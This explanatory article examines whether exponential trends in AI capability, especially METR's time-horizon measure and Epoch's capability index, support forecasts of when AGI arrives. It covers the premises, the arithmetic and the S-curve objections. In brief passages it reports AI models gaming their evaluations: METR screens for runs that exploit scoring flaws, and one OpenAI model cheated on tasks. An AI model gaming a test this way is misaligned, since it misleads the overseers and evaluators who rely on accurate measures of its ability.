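# Extrapolating exponential AI progress to AGI: the dispute and the premises behind it

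## The argument from trend lines to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions differ, which accounts for part of the dispute. Some forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by taking a measure of AI progress that has grown exponentially, extending the curve, and finding the year it crosses a level they equate with AGI. Others reject this method, many because they think the sources of current AI's success will not produce general ability.

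Informed people on both sides mostly accept that AI has improved quickly, but they disagree about what can be concluded from the steep trend. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a "responsible" scepticism in which people accept the direction AI is heading but doubt the speed and scale.

### How current models are trained

Arguments about trend lines often return to how AI models get their abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages. A modern model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers run examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths when the output is wrong. The model learns to translate a sentence or fix a bug this way, without anyone programming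 in the rules.

In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, often with images and audio, and an algorithm adjusts the network to predict that material better. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned facts, languages and programming conventions, though nobody set these as separate goals.

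In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. People can score attempts by saying which of several answers they prefer. In "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a computer program scores them, for instance by running the model's code against a set of tests. This works only for checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a machine can score quickly, and not for open-ended tasks, where success depends on judgment, context or slow feedback.

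A trained model can also do better if it gets more computing power for each question. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them to do this well. Software around the model can turn it into an agent by giving it tools and a memory and letting it act over many steps.

Earlier gains in AI came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing in pre-training. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computing at the time of use. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, revisits his March 2025 forecast that pre-training, reinforcement learning, computing at the time of use and agent software would all keep delivering gains through 2028. So far they have, and progress has been faster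 than his figures for a "continuation of trend" to the end of 2026.

A forecaster who fits one trend line to the whole period can treat this shift in methods as support, since capability kept rising through it. A sceptic can reply that recent progress depends heavily on tasks whose answers can be checked, and so may not be growth in the same capability.

### Moore, Moravec and Kurzweil

The habit of extrapolation predates these methods and comes from computer hardware. In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points for the number of components on a chip. The number was doubling every year, and Moore extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, reports that in 1975 Moore declared the projection fulfilled and lowered his forecast to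 a doubling every two years. In 1965 he had given little argument for why the trend would continue. He called the longer-term rate uncertain but saw no reason why it should not stay "nearly constant for at least 10 years", in a passage reproduced in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*. Chip makers then treated the prediction as a schedule to meet, which helped make it true.

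The roboticist Hans Moravec used such curves to estimate when machine intelligence would arrive. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, whose job robot vision programs can roughly copy. Those programs need about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 1 billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. From the trend in computing power per dollar, he predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s. He expected intelligence to follow from the hardware because AI programs had tended to improve at the pace at which researchers got faster computers.

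Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how these dates moved. In the 1970s he estimated that the brain performed a trillion operations per second, and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply the hardware in about ten years. No such effort was made. By the mid-1980s he had raised his estimate tenfold and expected a $10,000 machine to match it in 2020 or 2030. He later raised the estimate tenfold again, but computing costs had begun to fall faster, so he expected a $1,000 machine in about 2030. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had disagreed with the whole approach. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Much present-day scepticism about trend lines comes from that remark.

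In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023. He granted that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing roughly exponentially at first and then leveling off. But he argued that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, so the overall curve stays exponential. He also conceded that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and looked to reverse engineering the brain for the software.

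Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated computing power, which is an input to AI. The weak point in both forecasts was the link from computing power to ability, and it remains weak. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies yearly growth in computing per dollar (1.5 times), in spending on hardware (2.5 times) and in the efficiency of algorithms (3 times), and rounds the product down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". It leaves open whether capability also grows exponentially or only linearly. Many forecasters now avoid the problem by extrapolating a measure of what AI systems can do. The best known is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes successfully in half of its attempts.

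### The four premises

Stripped of any particular chart, the trend argument has four premises:

1. A measure of AI capability has grown exponentially.
2. The growth will continue long enough to reach the target.
3. The measure tracks general ability and not only the tasks measured.
4. A known level of the measure amounts to AGI.

Careful forecasters do not assert all four premises. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that it was growing exponentially, and extended the trend to tasks that take a person a month. They made the forecast conditional on the trend continuing and on the results carrying over to real-world work. Reading their chart as a forecast of AGI requires adding premise 4, which they do not assert. They warn in a footnote that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not the same as an AGI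 that can do a month of any work, though they add that such a system might be fairly general, because different AI abilities have risen together in the past.

Critics also dispute different parts of the argument. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dispute that the growth is exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the time-horizon data and found that the bend was already in the past. This objection is about curve fitting and does not depend on what the tasks were. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes premise 3. He compares task lengths estimated from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with figures for work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long.

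In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that trend extrapolation rests on observable data and has a decent record in neighbouring fields such as chips. Their main objections are that it assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and that nobody knows how benchmark scores relate to general intelligence. These objections concern premises 2 and 3, where most of the argument's risk lies.

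The argument needs all four premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four together about a 41% chance. The remaining 59% is the probability that this argument fails to show when AGI will arrive, not the probability that AGI is far off.

### Turning the premises into a date

If a quantity doubles at a fixed interval, its level after some time is the present level multiplied by 2 once for every doubling. The wait until a target is therefore the number of doublings needed, multiplied by the doubling time. The base-2 logarithm counts the doublings:

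**date = now + doubling time × log2(target level ÷ present level)**

Suppose a capability index stands at 10 today and doubles every year, and a forecaster believes that a score of 640 would amount to AGI. That is 64 times the present level, or six doublings (log2(64) = 6), so the forecaster predicts AGI in six years.

The forecast is much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the target. If the true target is 1,280, the wait grows from six years to seven. If it is 6,400, ten times the original figure, the wait is a little over nine years, because the higher target adds only a few doublings. But if the index doubles every two years instead of every year, every doubling takes twice as long and the wait becomes twelve years. Kurzweil relied on this when he said that being wrong about the brain by orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years.

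The same arithmetic can reveal a forecast's assumptions. Moravec's 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* estimated that computers fell short of brains by a factor of one million and that the gap could be closed in ten years. That would take about twenty doublings, or one every six months. On Moravec's own chart, transistor prices were falling a hundredfold per decade, which is a halving every eighteen months. At that pace, closing the gap would take thirty years. Only a huge rise in spending could have made up the difference.

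Forecasters also use the method on smaller gaps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) estimates that AI needs two doublings to do with 80% reliability what it now does with 50%, which was 14 months at the seven-month doubling time of that period. Naam's 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings, so it looks less damaging than it first appears. He also found that task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolated trend between June and October 2026, which is a more serious problem for the trend argument. If that slower growth lasts, the doubling time for real work is longer, and closing the gap will take longer too.

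The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which could be wrong in at least two ways. Growth may level off below the target, in which case AI never reaches it. Or AI systems may speed up AI research enough to shorten the doubling time as they improve, in which case the formula gives a date that is too late.

### The general view and the narrow view

None of this arithmetic can settle premise 3. People's opinions of it depend largely on what they think recent AI success consists of, and there are two broad views on that.

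The *general view* is that recent success reflects a broad ability that grows with scale. Pre-training is the natural evidence for this, since one simple objective, applied to a vast range of text, produced models that can translate, summarise and program. If this view is right, a model's results on a small set of test tasks are informative about its ability on the many tasks that were not tested.

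On the *narrow view*, recent success comes from computing power and training aimed at particular kinds of task. Proponents can point to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, since mathematics and code are easy to score and are among the areas where reasoning systems have advanced most. A rising index of performance on such tasks would then mostly reflect which tasks developers had focused on.

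If an index built from programming tasks has doubled six times, someone with the general view will expect the same models to have become much better at planning a clinical trial or running a negotiation, perhaps with a lag, while someone with the narrow view will expect much less improvement in those abilities. They can agree on every data point and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The two views also bear on premise 2, though less directly, because if each new area of competence needs its own stock of scored tasks, growth depends on developers continuing to find or build them. Many people hold a position in between, for example by taking the general view of pre-training and the narrow view of what reinforcement learning has added.

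Sarma and colleagues draw a similar line between "scaling maximalists", who expect more computing and AI-assisted research to produce AGI, and "paradigm shift advocates", who think deep learning needs substantial new ideas first. Their categories concern what AGI still requires, whereas the general and narrow views concern what past success rests on. The two usually go together, but one does not establish the other. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, describes a common argument that current progress is narrow and domain-specific, so general intelligence may need major breakthroughs, and therefore AI catastrophe is not imminent. The last step holds only if breakthroughs are slow to arrive, and the narrowness of present systems is not evidence about how long they will take.

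A person can reject the trend argument and still expect AGI soon. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks current language models are incapable of human-level intelligence and works on a different design. But in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance of much longer. Others distrust any fixed doubling time because they expect automated research to make progress faster than the trend. Someone can also fully accept the general view behind the trend argument and still think AGI is decades away, because they expect money or electricity to run short before the trend reaches that point.

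## What it means for AI capability to grow exponentially

Premise 1 of the trend argument is that a measure of AI capability has grown exponentially, which means it has multiplied by the same factor in every equal period. This is harder to check than it looks, even with a series of dated measurements, because capability has no natural unit in the way that length has the metre. The same progress can be exponential in one unit and linear in another.

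Most current claims of exponential growth rely on the time horizon. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes it as a chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

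### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, which numbered 170 in the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, and 7 are machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. Picking out which of four files is a shell script, one of the shortest tasks, takes 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. A program scores every task, so the suite includes only work that can be checked automatically.

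METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. They work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the arithmetic mean is two and a half. METR estimates the length of tasks for which it lacks reliable timings. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A co-author of the paper wrote in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the cost was over $150,000 and that METR had made the fewest tasks it could get away with.

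In *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), METR researcher David Rein explained why METR uses time as its measure. Most benchmarks are made harder by using questions that fewer people can answer. Models looked like geniuses by that standard because they could solve olympiad mathematics, yet they still failed at slightly complicated errands. Rein wanted a measure that excludes expertise and is closer to the number of actions a task requires. Filan objected that this measure understates real differences in difficulty. People who can solve a simple differential equation may do so as quickly as other people multiply 67 by 34 by hand, but the equation is harder in an obvious sense. Rein agreed that the measure leaves out this kind of difficulty and said that METR does this intentionally.

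The AI's turn comes next. METR connects the model to agent software that gives it tools, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

**p = σ(β(log h − log t))**

Here t is the time a task takes people and p is the model's chance of success on it. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The fit chooses two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the rearranged formula for any other success rate:

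**horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)**

### One model worked through

For example, METR first estimated GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). So h is 137 minutes. At 80%, (1/p − 1) is 1/4, which gives 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), and β is about 0.81.

Those two numbers determine the whole curve. GPT-5's predicted chance of success is 98% on a one-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

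A model's success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length, which METR's curve doesn't show. METR reports in the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore reflects which tasks a model can do at least as much as how reliable it is on any one of them. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because the curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, while a real batch of tasks includes unusually hard ones.

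A few tasks can also shift the fitted curve. The 2025 paper gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the model solved nearly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. But the model failed all six tasks between two and four hours long, which lowered the curve.

To estimate the trend, METR takes the models that were the best available when they came out, plots log h against release date, and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Two points are enough for a rough estimate. In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 (March 2023) to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every five months. METR's line through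 all the leading models since 2023 gives a somewhat shorter doubling time.

### The successive estimates

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Rein told Filan that the first version of the chart, from December 2024, covered only that year's models and showed a doubling every four months. The team then added older models to see how far back the trend went, and the doubling time over the longer period was seven months. In September 2025, Rein guessed, with low confidence, that progress was now on the four-month trend, though he called fitting separate lines to 10 or 15 points "pretty sketchy".

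In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its task suite, with 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. For models since 2023, it was 131 days, compared with 165 under the old suite. Changing the tasks therefore shortened the estimated doubling time by about 20%, even though the two sets of models largely overlapped. Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

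METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

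| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Version 1.1, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The newest estimate of the doubling time is longer than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2024, so the estimates do not show doubling getting steadily faster. Forecasts depend heavily on which estimate is used. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, about two doublings above a 40-hour week. Those two doublings take about seven months at the newest rate and fourteen at the oldest.

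Estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but an error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is expected because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if METR tended to give harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

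### Why long horizons became hard to read

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If a model solves most of the longest tasks in the suite, there are too few failures to locate the 50% point directly, and the estimate has to come from extrapolating the logistic curve.

METR's suite reached that state early in 2026. METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours,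 with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra doubted that agents would still be failing half of 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A reading of 20 or 40 hours on that suite meant little more than that the model was very good at nearly all of METR's tasks.

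In this range, the fit could also lower a model's horizon when its results improved. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes reduces its horizon by about a quarter, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis (2026) describes this in the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*.

### What a time horizon does not mean

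The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the task takes a person. People often take them to be how long an AI can work alone, which is the first misreading on a list METR keeps. When an AI agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person, partly because it can often write a program in one go. A METR (2026) note on the limitations of the 2025 paper, written by one of the paper's main authors, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

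A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a serial 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR has in mind work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

METR measures time horizons mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons there differ in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

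METR's two-hour figure refers to the time a new hire or freelancer would need with only the written instructions, not the time needed by someone who knows the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours might take an insider between 7 and 24 minutes. For these reasons, and because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

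### How Epoch builds its capability index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the main alternative to the time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number and does not require timing people on tasks. Epoch has data on about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, but the typical model has scores on only a minority of the benchmarks, so a plain average would favour models that had taken easy tests.

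Lewis sets out the equation Epoch uses to get around this:

**score = σ(α(C − D))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, since σ(2) is 0.88. A model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart.

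Epoch cannot observe C, D or α, so it estimates them by finding the values that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once. Models that have taken more than one benchmark make it possible to place the others on a common scale. For example, an old model and a new one that share no benchmark can still be compared if a middling model has taken both the easy benchmark the old one took and the hard benchmark the new one took. Examiners use the same family of methods, item response theory, to compare pupils who sat different exam papers.

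The zero and the unit of the resulting scale are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 100 to every C and D, or if we double every C and D and halve every α. Epoch first put GPT-5 at 2.7 and now puts it at 150 only because it changed the convention. It therefore makes no sense to say that the index has doubled or that it grows by some percentage a year. The relative sizes of differences don't depend on the convention, so one can ask whether one gap is twice as large as another. But Lewis argues that even these depend on Epoch's choice of the logistic function. In Epoch's own paper on the index, a clipped straight line fitted the scores about equally well.

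### The same progress on two scales

On a chart of recent years, Epoch's index looks fairly straight, while METR's horizon curves upward. Lewis's central point is that the two charts show essentially the same trend on different scales, and the equations support this. Inside the brackets, Epoch's equation has capability minus difficulty (C − D), and METR's has log h − log t. If C corresponds to log h and D to log t, the equations are the same apart from the slope. An index that rises by a constant amount each year then corresponds to a horizon that multiplies by a constant factor each year.

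Suppose that the leading model scores 130 on an index, that the top score rises by 10 points a year, and that the length of tasks models can complete, their horizon, grows eightfold with every 10 points. If the horizon starts at 5 minutes, it is 40 minutes after one year, 5 hours 20 minutes after two, and nearly 43 hours after three. The same progress can be accurately described as a steady 10 points a year or as a horizon that grows by 35 minutes in the first year and 37 hours in the third.

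Forecasters already convert between the scales. Naam converted index scores into METR's units to get a current time horizon to compare with company data. The result was 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models as of 1 September 2026.

The share of METR's tasks that a model solves is a third scale, and it also rises in roughly a straight line. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about six percentage points more of the tasks. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* compares two models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 solved 66% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 75% and had a horizon about three times as long. A sceptic could describe the same year as one in which enormous investment raised the score by a few percentage points.

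Of these scales, the horizon has the advantage that time has a true zero, so "the horizon doubled" is a meaningful claim about the length of tasks. It does not follow that capability doubled. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes on METR's corrected figures, and Opus 4.6 has 719. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, this one version update would be a bigger advance than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept.

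Lewis suspects that the exponential trend reflects how steeply the time people need rises as tasks get harder for them, rather than how AI improves. A doctoral student in mathematics might answer an exam question in an hour that would take an amateur weeks of textbook study, but we would hesitate to call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves by equal steps will have a time horizon that doubles at equal intervals. Lewis grants that the numbers fit either reading, so no measurement of this kind can settle whether "true" capability is growing exponentially.

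The choice of unit has little effect on a forecast date. In the example above, 170 on the index and a horizon of about 341 hours are the same target, which the models reach after four years. The formula for dates in the previous section takes a logarithm, so it already uses the straight-line scale. But the unit does matter when people argue from the shape of the curve. AI gains more each year than it did the year before when progress is measured in hours, but not when it is measured in index points. A forecaster who expects economic effects to grow exponentially needs an argument beyond the exponential growth of task lengths.

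### Whether the choice of tasks creates the exponential

*How to game the METR plot* takes this criticism further, arguing that METR's method would produce an exponential almost whatever happened, because the doubling pattern "pops out almost tautologically" once METR assumes a logistic curve. To test this, its author discarded the information about which tasks each model had solved, kept only the overall share solved, gave every model the same slope of 0.7, and still recovered the trend.

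A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the logistic curve was not responsible for the exponential trend, having fitted a quite different curve and still got an exponential. Another commenter assumed no fixed curve, estimated success at each length using only tasks close to that length, and found a similar trend with wider error bars. The employee attributed the exponential mainly to METR's tasks being spread roughly evenly over the *logarithm* of their length and to models' raw scores rising at a roughly constant rate. It also helps that models consistently do worse on longer tasks, since otherwise a single horizon would not summarise their results.

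Even with this reply, part of the objection holds. METR chose tasks that take from seconds to many hours, so each equal increase in the share of tasks solved roughly doubles the time horizon. The task lengths therefore explain why steady gains show up as exponential growth, but not why the gains were steady or when the next one will come. If models had stalled for a year, the horizon would have stayed flat. METR's design also did not guarantee that tasks that take humans longer would be harder for models. Task length does predict average success, but much less closely when the tasks that take only seconds are left out. It accounts for 83% of the variation across the whole suite and about half without those tasks.

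Claims of *acceleration* depend more on the choice of tasks. METR's horizon and Epoch's index both bend upward in 2024, but Lewis suggests that the choice of tasks could explain both bends. METR's suite combines a set of tasks that take seconds with a set of longer ones, and scores begin to climb faster at about the point where models finish the first set and move into the second. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, constant progress would produce such a bend. Epoch's index may have a similar problem, because benchmarks released from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning that new models were trained for. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit the data too.

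Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures but not on a fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Epoch notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change there. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning.

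## Whether the curve will stay exponential

Premise 2 of the trend argument is that growth will continue long enough to reach the target. The dispute over this premise is about whether growth will slow before AI reaches the level a forecaster equates with AGI. Nobody in the dispute thinks AI capability can double forever, and sceptics usually expect an S-curve, in which growth starts to slow at an inflection point and capability levels off at a ceiling.

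### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

Let x be the value an exponential would have reached by some date, and let K be the ceiling. The S-curve that starts out the same way has the value

**Kx / (K + x)**

If x is an exponential curve and K is the ceiling on growth, the corresponding S-curve is Kx/(K + x). While x is small compared with K, the S-curve is almost equal to x. It reaches its inflection point when x equals K, where its value is half of K. The S-curve is always below the exponential, by a fraction x/(K + x) of x.

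In November 2025 the longest time horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. At 5 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours is about 5% below the exponential. If the ceiling is 10,000 hours, the gap is 0.05%, or nine seconds. METR cannot measure horizons nearly that precisely. Its current figure for Opus 4.5, reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, is 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. A METR researcher wrote in January 2026 that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

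Estimating the ceiling from a measurement is even less reliable. If the exponential curve is at 5 hours and METR measures 4.9, the formula gives a ceiling of 245 hours. A measurement of 4.5 would give 45 hours, and 4.99 would give about 2,500. This is one reason METR does not fit S-curves to its data. METR warns that small differences in the early part of the curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

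A slowdown should be easier to detect in the doubling time than in single horizons, because most measurement errors affect the doubling time less. On an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling AI has already reached. At 10% of the ceiling growth is 10% slower, and at the inflection point it is half as fast. METR (2026) estimates in version 1.1 that the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. A 10% slowdown would lengthen the doubling time to about 146 days, well inside the interval, and a 20% slowdown would lengthen it to 164, just outside. So AI could be a fifth of the way to its ceiling before the slowdown was clear in the data. Even that is optimistic, because the interval describes an average over three years and a recent slowdown would affect only the last few models.

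*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the version 1.1 data: an exponential, two curves that grow faster than an exponential, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The exponential reached one-month tasks in September 2028 on average, the fastest curve reached them in November 2027, and the curve that levels off almost never reached them. A METR employee replied that the longer record, back to GPT-2 in 2019, should favour the exponential or a slightly faster curve. When the author added the earlier models, all four shapes still fitted about equally well.

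Measurement has become less precise as models have improved, so more data helps less than it normally would. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of METR's November 2026 update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Metavert gives an example from June, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. A range that wide could easily hide a bend in the true trend. Conversely, if a test suite runs out of hard tasks, horizons can appear to level off while models are still improving.

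The scale used to measure progress can also bend the curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty climbs steeply on either side of that range. If AI improved at a constant rate, its measured horizon would therefore rise quickly from 3 minutes to 30 and then appear to slow down. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that a change in slope around those lengths may reflect the tasks more than a change in AI progress.

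Cotra expects a different distortion for long tasks. Teams routinely split up projects that take months, which they can't usefully do with an hour of debugging. If AI agents could also divide up long projects, those that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any length, and the horizon would shoot up without a matching rise in ability. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

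### The S-curve fitted by Ge, Bastani and Bastani

The preprint by Ge and colleagues, dated 9 February 2026, is the best-known attempt to show that the curve has already begun to bend. They fitted an S-curve to METR's data on the 15 models that METR counted as the best at the time of release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had said that an S-curve fitted to its data would bend far in the future.

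An S-curve bends at half its ceiling, so we can estimate the ceiling by doubling the time horizons of models from around the time of the bend. On METR's original task suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a bend. Their second model treats a system's horizon as the product of two abilities:

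**horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)**

The base term covers what a system gains from pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning. The reasoning term covers what it gains from training to work through problems step by step, and is zero for systems without that training. Each term follows its own S-curve over time, and γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. On this account, bigger models and more data drove growth until they became too expensive, and reasoning drove it after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The fitted base curve bends on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

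They support this with a theorem about products of S-curves. Take k of them, with bends spaced evenly at a distance α of at least 2:

**f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)**

Here σ is the logistic function from the previous section and x is time. Before the first bend, f grows in proportion to e^(kx). Between the first bend and the last, f is close to exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). After the last bend, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

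When we multiply quantities, their growth rates add. Each S-curve contributes a growth rate of about 1 until it bends and almost nothing afterwards. With five of them, the total growth rate starts at about 5, falls by about 1 at each bend, and ends near zero. On a chart this can look like one long exponential, although the growth rate is falling throughout.

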